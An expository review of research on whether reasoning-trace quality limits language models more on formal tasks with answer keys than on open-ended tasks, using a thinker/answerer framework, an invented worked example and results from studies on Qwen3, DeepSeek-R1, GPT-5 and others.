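# Why reasoning quality limits language models on formal tasks more than on open-ended ones

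## The claim and the terms it needs

Many large language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Given a geometry problem, such a model produces a page or more of attempts, checks and corrections before it states the result. It does the same when a user asks for advice about a job offer or the opening of a short story. One view holds that the quality of this reasoning matters much more on formal tasks, whose answers someone can check against a fixed standard, than on open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers and no answer key. On this view, reasoning quality largely determines the score on formal tasks, while performance on open-ended tasks depends more on the ability of the model that writes the final text.

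Li, Pang and Yu (2026) state this view most plainly in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, training in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones.) After an experiment with three sizes of one model, they call thinking the clear "bottleneck" in formal reasoning, and write that for general questions "the answering model capacity remains a dominant factor". This view contains at least three claims, and distinguishing them requires some terms, because evidence for one may not support the others.

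### How a model produces reasoning and then an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", it assigns a high probability to "all" and a very low one to "of". In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. To generate text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass and yields one token, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes. Because the text already written is part of the input for each new token, reasoning written early can affect an answer written later.

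The network consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A name such as "8B" means the model has eight billion of them. Researchers often use this count to estimate a model's capacity, meaning everything the model can do because of its size and training, including the facts it has absorbed and its command of language. The estimate is rough because capacity also depends on the amount of training text and computation.

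In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed how much a few written steps can improve a model's answers. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a solved example with only its answer, the model's answer was 27. When the solved example included its working, the model produced the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which gave the correct answer. The same model was used both times, without retraining, and only the prompt differed. Wei and colleagues called such intermediate steps a chain of thought. This report calls the text of these steps the trace.

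In those 2022 experiments, the method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning traces and did worse than when they wrote none.

Developers have since trained the habit into the models, and a model with such training is called a reasoning model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, describe its output as two segments: a reasoning trace, usually enclosed between an opening and a closing marker, and then a self-contained answer. One network writes both in a single stream. Zhang and colleagues studied three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1. They found that the answer tokens put substantial weight on the trace tokens through attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier text. They could also flip the answer by altering the network's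 internal activity at key trace tokens, so the answer depends partly on the trace, at least in these models.

Some models can answer with or without a trace. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, appears most often in experiments on this subject. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its developers fine-tuned a reasoning model on a mix of examples with reasoning and examples with an empty reasoning block. To turn thinking off, the software starts the model's reply with an empty block (an opening marker followed immediately by a closing one), and the model goes straight to the answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) prints both versions of the prompt for the request "Write a poem about the ocean," and they differ only in the empty block.

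This gives a clean comparison, with the same parameters and the same question. The difference between the two scores is the reasoning gain:

$$\text{reasoning gain} = \text{score with a trace} - \text{score without a trace}$$

The comparison is not entirely clean, because "without a trace" can mean different things. Zhang and colleagues found that an empty block did not suppress reasoning well in the R1 models, so they filled the block with a sentence stating that the thinking was finished. In both conditions, they also told the models to reason step by step on mathematics problems. A model that can't use its reasoning block can still work through some steps in the visible answer. When it does, the measured gain understates what written steps contribute.

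Qwen3 also lets the user set a thinking budget, which limits the length of the trace. When the trace reaches the limit, the software cuts it off and inserts an instruction to give the solution now because time is short. The model then answers from the reasoning it has so far. A trace is ordinary text, so software can shorten it, delete it or pass it to another model.

### Two roles that one model usually plays

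The thinker is the model that writes the trace, and the answerer is the model that reads the question and the trace and writes the answer. Usually one model does both, which makes it hard to tell which role limits the result. If an 8B model outscores a 1.7B model with thinking on for both, the larger model probably wrote a better trace, but it may also be better at turning a given trace into an answer. The score doesn't separate these advantages, and neither does the reasoning gain, which measures how much a model's own trace helps it but not how much a better trace would have helped.

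The remedy is to give the two roles to different models. Li and colleagues have one model write the trace, then place it in a second model's reply as though the second model had written it, and the second model continues with the answer. The terms thinker and answerer come from Khalafyan's *Better Thinking or a Bigger Model?* (2025), which puts the trace before the question and has the answerer produce only the letter of a multiple-choice option. Cheng, Chen and colleagues call the two models provider and receiver in *Reasoning that Travels* (2026). In the notation of *CoT-X* (2025), which studies how to compress traces for cheaper models, a thinking model $M_t$ turns a question $q$ into a trace $r = M_t(q)$, and an answering model $M_a$ produces $M_a(q, r)$.

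Write $S(t, a)$ for the average score when thinker $t$ works with answerer $a$. Two differences then matter:

$$\text{thinker effect} = S(t_{\text{strong}}, a) - S(t_{\text{weak}}, a)$$

$$\text{answerer effect} = S(t, a_{\text{strong}}) - S(t, a_{\text{weak}})$$

Each comparison replaces one model and keeps the other. The result can depend on which model is kept, so a single number for the thinker effect is usually an average across the kept models.

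These definitions assume that the answerer does no further reasoning of its own. Cheng and colleagues ran their experiments both with the reasoning block closed, so that the receiving model had to answer from the text it had, and with the block left open, so that it could go on reasoning. When the block is open, the answerer is also partly a thinker, so a gain from a stronger answerer may come from better reasoning.

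Replacing the thinker changes the soundness of the reasoning, but also the trace's style, its length, and whether it states the final answer outright. Cheng and colleagues call this last problem answer leakage, because the answerer then only has to copy the answer from the trace. Length can vary greatly. Khalafyan's smallest thinker, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote an average of 14,566 tokens per question, while the largest, with about 14 billion, wrote 4,639.

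"Quality" therefore needs a definition that does not depend on how a trace looks. Li and colleagues supply one. They fix a trace $T$, sample $n$ answers from it (eight, in their case), score each, and take the mean:

$$\text{quality}(T) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the score of the $k$-th answer. A good trace is one from which good answers follow. This makes quality relative to the answerer, and a trace that serves one model well may serve another badly. Qwen3 may be a kind case in this respect. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that the smaller Qwen3 models acquired their two modes by learning from the family's flagships, so a small Qwen3 answerer probably finds a larger sibling's trace easier to use than a stranger's.

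A larger thinker writes better traces because it has more capacity, so the claim's usual wording is also misleading when it contrasts "reasoning" with "capacity". The experiments compare the value of extra capacity before and after the trace is complete.

### Three claims and an invented example

The word "bottleneck" comes from production lines. *Bottlenecks in serial production lines* (Kuo, Lim and Meerkov, 1996) defines it as the machine whose production rate the whole system's performance is most sensitive to. The paper adds that in a factory one can neither measure these sensitivities while the line runs nor calculate them efficiently beforehand. With language models, it is fairly easy to estimate them by swapping one model and scoring the answers again. In this report, the bottleneck is the role in which a better model raises the score most. The comparison is fair only if both roles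 get the same upgrade, say from a 1.7B to an 8B model. The result may also hold only for that upgrade, because a role that limits a pair of small models need not limit a pair of large ones.

The headline claim now divides into three:

- (A) The reasoning gain is larger on formal tasks than on open-ended ones.
- (B) On formal tasks the thinker effect exceeds the answerer effect.
- (C) On open-ended tasks the thinker effect is small and the answerer effect is larger.

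Claim A is about having a trace, while Claims B and C are about the quality of the trace. Every score relevant to B and C comes from an answerer that had a trace.

The following numbers are invented. They are scores for a weak and a strong model on one formal task and one open-ended task. The formal score is the percentage of answers that are correct, and the open-ended score is the percentage of answers that a judge prefers to a fixed reference answer.

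| Invented scores | Formal, weak answerer | Formal, strong answerer | Open-ended, weak answerer | Open-ended, strong answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak thinker | 40 | 46 | 30 | 50 |
| Strong thinker | 76 | 80 | 36 | 58 |

On the formal task, replacing the weak thinker with the strong one adds 76 − 40 = 36 points when the answerer is weak and 80 − 46 = 34 when it is strong, so the average thinker effect is 35. Replacing the weak answerer with the strong one adds 46 − 40 = 6 points with the weak trace and 80 − 76 = 4 with the strong trace, so the average answerer effect is 5. The thinker is therefore the bottleneck, and claim B holds. On the open-ended task, the thinker effects are 6 and 8, averaging 7, and the answerer effects are 20 and 22, averaging 21, so the answerer is the bottleneck and claim C holds. On each task, the two averages add up to the full gap between the weak and strong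 models working alone, which is 40 points on the formal task and 28 on the open-ended one.

An experimenter who never separated the roles would see only what each model scores working alone, which is 40 and 80 on the formal task. Those two scores are equally compatible with the opposite finding. If they stayed the same but the 46 were 78 and the 76 were 42, the thinker effect would fall to 2, the answerer effect would rise to 38, and Claim B would be false.

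Testing claim A requires scores without a trace, which the table does not contain. Suppose the weak and strong models score 25 and 50 on the formal task when they answer directly, and 29 and 54 on the open-ended one. With their own traces, they gain 15 and 30 points on the formal task but only 1 and 4 on the open-ended one, so claim A holds. If the direct scores on the open-ended task were 5 and 20 instead, the gains there would be 25 and 38, larger than on the formal task, and claim A would fail. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases, so claims B and C are unaffected.

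Traces can also hurt performance. Khalafyan found that every answerer scored below the 25% expected from guessing when given traces from the smallest thinker. If bad traces hurt and good ones help on a task, the average reasoning gain could be near zero even when the thinker effect is very large.

Claim C has two halves, and here too one can be true without the other. The answerer can have a larger effect than the thinker without the thinker's effect being small. In Li and colleagues' own scores on open-ended prompts, replacing the smallest thinker with the largest raised the score by 6 to 11 points, depending on the answerer.

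The claims also differ in how hard they are to test. Claim B compares two effects on the same task and scale, as does the part of claim C that ranks the answerer above the thinker. Claim A compares a gain in the percentage of correct answers with a gain in a judge's preferences, and a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. Claim C has the same problem if "small" means small compared with the thinker effect on formal tasks.

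## What counts as a formal task and what as an open-ended one

A mathematics word problem has an answer key and one acceptable answer, which is a few characters long and takes several steps to find. A short story has no key, runs to pages, and could go well in countless ways. If a reasoning trace helps with the word problem more than with the story, any of these differences could be the cause. The labels "formal" and "open-ended" hide this, because they run together at least five properties of a task:

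1. Whether a fixed standard exists for checking the answer. Usually this is an answer key, but a set of tests can do the same job for a program.
2. Whether the question offers options to choose from.
3. How many acceptable answers there are that differ in substance.
4. How long the answer is.
5. How many dependent steps it takes to find the answer. A dependent step needs the result of an earlier one. In the cafeteria problem, nobody can add 3 and 6 before subtracting 20 from 23. Listing ten capital cities takes ten acts of recall, but none of them needs another.

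The existence of a standard is the only property that defines a formal task. The other four properties often accompany it, but some common tasks combine the five in less familiar ways.

| Task | Fixed standard | Options | Acceptable answers | Length of answer | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science question | Yes | Yes | One | One letter | None to many |
| Written proof | Yes, the rules of logic | No | Many | Lines to pages | Many |
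| Program with tests | Yes, the tests | No | Many | Lines to thousands of lines | Several to many |
| Factual essay | For single facts only | No | Many | Pages | Few |
| Medical advice | In part | No | Several | Paragraphs | Few to many |
| Sonnet with a fixed rhyme scheme | For the form only | No | Countless | 14 lines | Few |

The column for steps is the roughest, since an expert may simply remember what a beginner has to derive.

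A formal task need not have a short or unique answer. Proofs and programs are formal tasks even though two correct solutions may have little in common. Writing an essay is open-ended because, although a reader can check every date in it, there is no answer key for ranking two accurate essays. A prompt for a sonnet can be either kind of task, depending on the scoring. It is formal if only the rhymes count, since a program can check them, and open-ended if a judge decides which of two sonnets is better.

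Medical advice is the most useful of these cases for testing the claims. A patient's message has several good replies and some dangerous ones, with no answer key to separate them. Finding a good reply may still take a chain of steps, from the symptoms to a likely cause and then to a treatment that is compatible with the patient's other drugs. Reasoning traces should therefore improve medical advice if they help because a task has dependent steps, but not if they help only where an answer key exists.

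### Two meanings of "open-ended"

Researchers use "open-ended" in two senses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) defines open-ended queries as those that "admit a wide range of plausible answers with no single ground truth". The researchers had GPT-4o sort short requests from real chatbot conversations, and it labelled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. Creative writing made up 58% of the open-ended queries, and 23.6% asked for an explanation of a concept (a query could carry several labels). In the other sense, a question is open-ended if it comes without answer options to choose from, so "What is 17 × 23?" counts as open-ended even though 391 is the only correct answer.

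The second sense can make a well-controlled study seem to refute claim A. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) used one teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to answer 1.6 million prompts twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. The study then trained student models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the answers with reasoning, on the direct answers, or on mixtures. Students of the same size therefore differed only in whether their training answers contained reasoning. This comparison addresses the same question as the reasoning gain, although the reasoning gain compares one model with itself.

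The study's 12 benchmarks fall into four groups, by subject (general or mathematical) and by format (multiple-choice or "open-ended"). In three of the four groups, after training on general prompts, a 3B student that had learned to reason matched or nearly matched a 14B student that had learned to answer directly. In the fourth, general multiple choice, reasoning helped less consistently, and direct answering remained competitive below 1.5B. When the training data mixed reasoning with direct answers, accuracy on general multiple choice levelled off once a quarter of the data contained reasoning. Accuracy on the "open-ended" groups kept rising as the share of reasoning grew, especially in mathematics.

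So reasoning seems to help most on mathematics and on open-ended tasks, which supports half of claim A and contradicts the other half. The list of benchmarks removes the conflict, because five of the six "open-ended" ones use questions with known answers. GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME ask for a mathematical result, and SQuAD and CoQA ask the model to find the answer in a passage. On all five, a judge model received the correct answer and decided whether the student's answer meant the same. The sixth, IFEval, asks for texts that obey explicit rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Many texts could meet these rules, but the judge checked only the rules, not the quality of the writing.

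All six are therefore formal tasks. The first five use free-form questions, which each have a correct answer that the model must write itself. The study compares free-form questions with multiple choice and has no results on stories or advice, so it neither confirms nor contradicts claim A.

The study also contains a capacity threshold of seven billion parameters, which concerns the computation a model uses. A reasoning model writes far more tokens, and reasoning multiplied the computation per answer by about 7 on the free-form groups and by 10 to 15 on general multiple choice. A user could spend the same computation on a larger model that answers directly. The question is then which configurations lie on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other configuration is more accurate with the same computation or less.

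The answer changed somewhat between versions of the paper. In the 2025 version, student models trained partly on reasoning data reached the training-compute frontier at 0.5B on general free-form questions, but only at 7B on general multiple choice. A later version, retitled *Scale or Reason?*, covers 18 benchmarks, including new results on law, code and physics. According to its abstract, reasoning reaches the frontier only on "open-ended" tasks and only at 7B and above. A curriculum with 25 to 50% reasoning data captures most of the benefit with much less compute.

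Cost aside, the 2025 version has no such threshold for free-form questions, because more reasoning data raised accuracy at every student size. But when the students trained on mathematics alone, reasoning began to beat direct answers in accuracy at around 1.5B parameters on mathematical tasks, at 7B on general multiple choice, and only at 14B on general free-form questions.

### What options change

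Boizard and colleagues' groups contain different questions as well as different formats, so they can't isolate the effect of options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, kept the questions the same. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options, and corrected for lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers a share $A_{FT}$ of the questions correctly in free text. If it guessed among $k$ options on all the others, it would score $A_{FT} + (1 - A_{FT})/k$. Whatever its actual multiple-choice score $A_{MC}$ adds to that is what Raman and colleagues call exploitation:

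$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

If a hypothetical model scores 60% in free text, guessing among four options on the questions it missed would raise its score to 70%. If it actually scores 80% with the options shown, $E$ is 10 points.

Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored much higher on multiple choice than on free-text questions. When models had to reason before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to what they could do without options. Models evidently use the reasoning trace differently when they can see the options, since they can try each one in the question or eliminate the implausible ones without deriving the answer.

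Multiple-choice options can also be what makes a question gradable. Raman and colleagues removed the questions whose wording depended on the options from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, which left 7,130 of 12,032. Some of the remaining questions still had no gradable free-text answer. One is whether a state court should look to federal or state law, and each option pairs a choice with a reason. Without the options, a model would have to write a short legal argument.

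Multiple-choice options sometimes lower the scores of models that reason. *To Think or Not To Think*, a 2026 paper, tested models on theory-of-mind questions, which ask who believes what about whom. When the options were removed from one benchmark, the reasoning models' scores rose substantially, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 0.557 to 0.510. With the options present, the reasoning models had often abandoned step-by-step deduction and looked for superficial reasons to pick one.

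The format of the training questions affects a model's reasoning style. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) compared a model trained on multiple-choice questions with one trained on free-form questions, using the same test prompts. The multiple-choice model tended to explore several approaches early and wrote concisely. The free-form model followed one approach and kept checking it, and it used the word "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice model.

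### How much models reason when told not to

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned thinking off in six models (or to its minimum, for Gemini) and examined any text that still came before the final answer. A judge model, GPT-5.5, classified whether that text contained at least one step of explicit inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. On a sample of 600 responses, five human annotators agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on average.

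Lei and colleagues also tried two ways of suppressing the remaining reasoning. They instructed the models to answer directly without reasoning, and for four of the models they tried beginning the reply with "The answer is" and an open box, so that the answer had to come next. Their third format, which they call open-ended, again consists of free-form mathematics from GSM8K and MATH.

| | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Free-form mathematics |
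|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with explicit inference, thinking off | 5.15% | 45.57% | 99.69% |
| The same, with an instruction not to reason | 0.12% | 5.39% | 62.00% |
| Accuracy, thinking off (four models) | 83.85% | 77.68% | 83.78% |
| Accuracy, reply begins with the answer (four models) | 74.66% | 59.93% | 32.76% |

The models almost always reasoned on free-form mathematics even with thinking turned off, and making them answer at once lowered their score by 51 points. A small part of that drop comes from replies with no usable answer in the first box, but such replies were twice as common on multiple choice, so they can't be why the score fell most on free-form mathematics.

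The increase in reasoning across the three columns may not come only from the wider range of possible answers, because the columns also differ in subject, and everything in the last one is mathematics. Lei and colleagues therefore took questions with numerical answers from two multiple-choice tests and rewrote each in the other two formats. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B reasoned explicitly in 36.90% of the yes/no versions (which propose an answer and ask whether it is correct), 86.95% of the multiple-choice versions and 90.14% of the free-form versions. The order is the same, but the gap between multiple choice and free-form is 3 points instead of 54. The 54-point gap is an average over six models and the 3-point gap comes from one, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the original gap probably came from the mathematics and not from the missing options. The model reasoned far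 less often when it was given a proposed answer to check, even though the underlying questions were identical.

The subject also makes a difference when the format stays the same. On four-option questions from MMLU, another test of academic subjects, Qwen3-32B reasoned explicitly in 4.1% of responses in the humanities and 59.7% in science and mathematics. Science and mathematics had the highest rate in all four models that Lei and colleagues compared, although for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the lead over the humanities was less than a percentage point. This fits the idea that the need for written reasoning depends more on whether later steps build on earlier ones than on the format.

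These results also show that reasoning in the visible answer distorts the measured reasoning gain most on free-form mathematics. With thinking off, nearly all responses there contain such reasoning, compared with about one in twenty on yes/no questions. Free-form mathematics is the typical formal task in experiments, so understating its gain probably biases the experiments against claim A. The same correction cannot be applied to essays or stories because it needs a boundary between the final answer and the text before it, which they lack.

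### Measuring how many answers a prompt allows

Four of the five properties are fairly easy to judge by looking at a task. The number of acceptable answers is harder, and Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, tried to measure it. They define $G_t(p)$ as the set of all correct outputs for a prompt $p$, with outputs that mean the same counted together, and $G_m(p)$ as the set that a model $m$ could actually produce. The two sizes differ by an error:

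$$|G_m(p)| = |G_t(p)| + \varepsilon_m(p)$$

The error is positive when a model makes up different wrong answers to a factual question, and negative when it writes nearly the same poem every time.

"Write an email to Dan" clearly allows fewer acceptable responses than "Write an email", even though nobody can count them. Yu and colleagues built 9,300 pairs of prompts on this principle and tested which statistics of a model's behaviour are higher for the prompt that allows more responses. The best was EigenScore, which converts several answers to one prompt (ten here) into vectors that represent their meaning and measures how spread out the vectors are. One of its two best variants ordered 74.7% of pairs correctly for the smallest Qwen3 model but only 58.6% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% by chance. A low figure may mean that the statistic is poor or that the model fails to vary its answers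 when it should. Yu and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations with this method, because they have to assume that the model's own error is small.

Yu and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B to compute EigenScore for 1,000 everyday requests, sorted by what the user wanted. If the score tracked the number of acceptable answers, advice should score well above factual questions. Advice averaged −1.61 and factual questions −1.63, a difference within the margin of error. Creative requests averaged −1.56. These figures deserve little weight, however, because they come from the original form of EigenScore, which had ordered only 51% of the test pairs correctly for this model. The same form gave −1.21 to a yes-or-no logic puzzle about where a cat was. On logic problems, the score seems to reflect how many routes the model might take to the answer rather than how many answers are acceptable.

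A wide range of possible answers also does not reliably go with long reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that higher scores were correlated with longer traces on three sets of mathematical and logical problems. When models had to pick one item from a list, the correlation was positive for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.46) but negative for the two larger ones (−0.39 and −0.25). In the everyday requests, traces for advice and factual questions were about the same length, at just under 300 tokens, while traces for professional problems were 656 tokens long.

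Another problem with any measure that samples a model's answers is that models repeat themselves. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended queries. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to one query was above 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, and less often that it is a weaver, although there are many other good metaphors for time.

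The alternative is to judge the prompt itself. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark for response diversity, uses a yes/no check of whether several clearly different answers are all plausible. It excludes closed factual questions, translation, rewriting and summarization. A sentence can have many good translations, but they differ mainly in wording, so applying the check requires deciding whether that makes them clearly different.

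## How much thinking improves answers on each kind of task

Testing claim A requires scoring one model twice on the same questions, once with a reasoning trace and once without. Researchers have published many such comparisons, but almost all of them use tasks with an answer key. They are therefore better evidence of how much reasoning helps on different formal tasks than of how formal tasks compare with open-ended ones.

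### The 2024 result on mathematics and symbols

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (CoT stands for chain of thought), Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with prompts for a direct answer, in 1,218 experiments. On average, written steps added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or keeping track of objects that change places, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues don't count this rise as an improvement from reasoning, because the direct answers used less computation. A fair test would give both methods the same amount, for instance by combining direct answers to several prompts.

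"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested 14 models on 20 datasets, telling them either to think step by step or to answer immediately. Thinking step by step raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics, and by up to 41.6 on MATH, whose problems are harder. On commonsense questions and reading comprehension, scores were about the same with either prompt. Thirteen of the datasets tested commonsense, knowledge or informal reasoning, giving 182 pairings of a model with a dataset. Step-by-step thinking brought a statistically significant gain in 59 of these pairings, and 26 of those 59 involved MMLU or MMLU-Pro, which mix mathematics with other subjects.

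Sprague and colleagues traced the source of the MMLU gain by separating the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for up to 95% of the gain. Because the response counts too, this test identifies the questions on which the model calculated, whatever their official subject.

Another experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. The models first turned each problem into a formal plan, which for GSM8K was a short Python program. They then stated the result immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to software to execute. For many models and datasets, the plan alone produced less than half of the improvement. Strong results required working through the plan, and in most settings the software did this better than the models. On these tasks, the trace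 therefore seems to help mainly by storing intermediate results, as expected if the gain depends on the number of dependent steps.

These results don't support claim A, because 19 of the 20 datasets have answer keys, which makes a commonsense question with five options as much a formal task as an equation. Sprague and colleagues showed that the gain on formal tasks ranges from almost nothing to 67 points, so having an answer key is a poor predictor of the gain.

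The remaining dataset, BiGGen Bench, asks for longer free-form responses, which a judge model scores from 1 to 5. The models either responded directly or planned the response first, and the judge saw only the response. Planning raised the number of responses scoring 4 or 5 only slightly, even though the benchmark includes mathematics and other reasoning questions. Sprague and colleagues suggest that planning ahead may not be enough to bring out a model's reasoning ability. They also hint at a simpler explanation when they say that free-form responses blur the line between the two conditions. A "direct" response of several paragraphs leaves room for reasoning, unlike a reply that must begin with a number. If so, part of the difference in how much reasoning first helps short and long answers comes from the baseline, and would remain even if both tasks needed the same amount of reasoning.

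The models in these experiments reasoned because a prompt told them to. Sprague and colleagues called for models trained more heavily to reason, and developers have since built them, largely with reinforcement learning. Models have also become better at answering without a reasoning trace, so on some established tests a trace can now improve scores only slightly.

### Reasoning models on mathematics and on ordinary requests

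Zhang and colleagues made the comparison with four reasoning models, the full DeepSeek-R1 and the three small models trained to imitate it. Thinking raised accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, by about 10 points in the small models and about 5 in the full one. These gains look modest beside the 41.6 points from 2024, but the baselines differ. In 2024 the models had to answer immediately, whereas the R1 models could still write out steps in the visible answer. (Other researchers have tried erasing the trace after the model has written it, which is a different test.)

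In a second run, the software always chose the most probable next token. The 8B model then scored 94.1% with thinking and 77.5% without, and the 1.5B model scored 95.6% and 86.8%. These scores are suspiciously high for such small models because Zhang and colleagues discarded answers that were unfinished or wrongly formatted. In the main run, which limited the small models to 10,000 tokens, only 373 of the 8B model's 500 answers with thinking passed this filter at the first attempt, compared with 465 without thinking. The comparison used the 355 questions that had a usable answer in both conditions, so the figures describe only problems on which the model finished thinking in time. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the 8B model could have scored at most 75% with thinking, and much of its gain might disappear. A higher token limit would presumably make some of those answers usable.

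For other subjects, Zhang and colleagues turned to WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and GPT-4o scored the answers. They left out the mathematical requests and sorted the rest into four groups:

- coding and data analysis
- creative tasks, including fiction, editing and role play
- information seeking, including advice
- reasoning and planning

Thinking improved scores for nearly every combination of model and group. The small models again gained more, while the full R1's average barely changed.

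As claim A predicts, thinking clearly improved the full R1's answers in mathematics but hardly improved its answers to general requests. The small models fit the claim less well, because thinking helped them with most kinds of request. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the full R1 has enough general knowledge to answer general requests without a reasoning trace. If they are right, thinking partly compensates for missing capacity, and experiments on small models will overstate how much thinking helps large ones on everyday questions.

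The WildBench average in the R1 result includes programming and planning, so even its small rise may not reflect any improvement in fiction or advice. The result also compares accuracy with a judge's scores, which may not be reliable.

A model can attend closely to its reasoning trace even when thinking improves the answer only slightly, as on general requests. Zhang and colleagues found broadly the same pattern of attention to the trace on WildBench as on MATH-500. Attention works through many small units called heads, and eight of the ten heads that attended most to the trace on WildBench were also in the top ten on MATH-500. These heads are mostly in the middle layers of the network. On mathematics, some of them shift their attention through the trace in order as the model writes its answer.

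To test whether the trace changes the answer, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of questions that differed in one condition, such as how many sides a pentagon has and how many a hexagon has. They copied the network's internal activity at a key token in the trace from one run into the other. In their worked example, this moved the prediction up to about halfway from one answer to the other. All the questions had one-word or one-digit answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the same is true of advice or stories.

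### Formal tasks with few steps

If dependent steps produce the gain, it should be smaller on questions that have an answer key but need little derivation. The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, can be used to check this fairly well because its logical reasoning and reading comprehension questions require different kinds of thinking but all have five options and one correct answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions from ten past LSATs, with thinking turned on and off.

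| | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Questions thinking corrected | Questions thinking spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, logical reasoning | 94.0% | 97.9% | 28 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, reading comprehension | 97.5% | 97.8% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5, logical reasoning | 95.3% | 99.1% | 26 | 2 |
| GPT-5, reading comprehension | 95.8% | 98.5% | 12 | 1 |

Thinking improved Claude Opus 4's answers on logic but not on reading, which Ku calls the most notable finding. Opus 4 had little room to improve on reading, since it missed only about ten of the 404 questions without thinking. Even so, thinking made almost as many reading answers wrong as it corrected, while on logic it corrected nine times as many as it made wrong. GPT-5 improved on both sections, and thinking removed about two-thirds of its reading errors. On a newer test of 77 questions, published after both models'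 training data ended, each model got one more reading question right with thinking. Ku concludes that thinking helps logical inference more than comprehension, though for GPT-5 the difference is small.

Recalling a fact should need even fewer steps than understanding a passage. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested this on two benchmarks, without letting the models look anything up. SimpleQA has questions about obscure facts, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. FRAMES has questions that require combining facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, where the model must recall the year before it can identify the album.

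| Accuracy | SimpleQA, thinking off | SimpleQA, thinking on | FRAMES, thinking off | FRAMES, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 22.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 18.3% |

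(For the two GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal setting, which produced no reasoning tokens on average.)

The two Qwen3 models behave as the step account predicts. Thinking did not improve their accuracy on single facts, but it doubled their accuracy when they had to combine facts. GPT-5's results are harder for the account to explain, because thinking also doubled its accuracy on single facts. That gain was larger, in points, than reasoning models usually get from thinking on mathematics when they can write steps in the answer.

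Part of GPT-5's gain on SimpleQA comes from answering more questions. Zhao and colleagues told it to reply only when sure, and it declined 55% of the questions without thinking and 44% with thinking. It also got more of its attempted questions right, 74% with thinking compared with 45% without, so the trace must have helped it recall or check facts. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not told to decline, attempted more questions with thinking, but the share of attempts that were correct fell slightly, from 38% to 36%. Because the prompts differed, the table is safer for comparing one model's two modes than for ranking the models by their gains. Sonnet 4's own prompts also differed slightly between modes, since the one with thinking told it to use its whole thinking budget.

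Sonnet 4 may have scored high on FRAMES without thinking for a similar reason. The prompt asked for the answer on its own line but did not forbid text before it, so the model could have found Picasso's year of death there and done most of the work it would otherwise do in a thinking trace.

Zhao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the limits of thinking on such questions. Someone's birthday does not follow from general principles, so a model can draw only on whatever information about it is in its parameters. Thinking can help the model find a fact that a direct answer would miss, but it cannot create information the model never learned. This would explain why a modest amount of thinking often helps and more adds little. When o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, used over eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy hardly changed.

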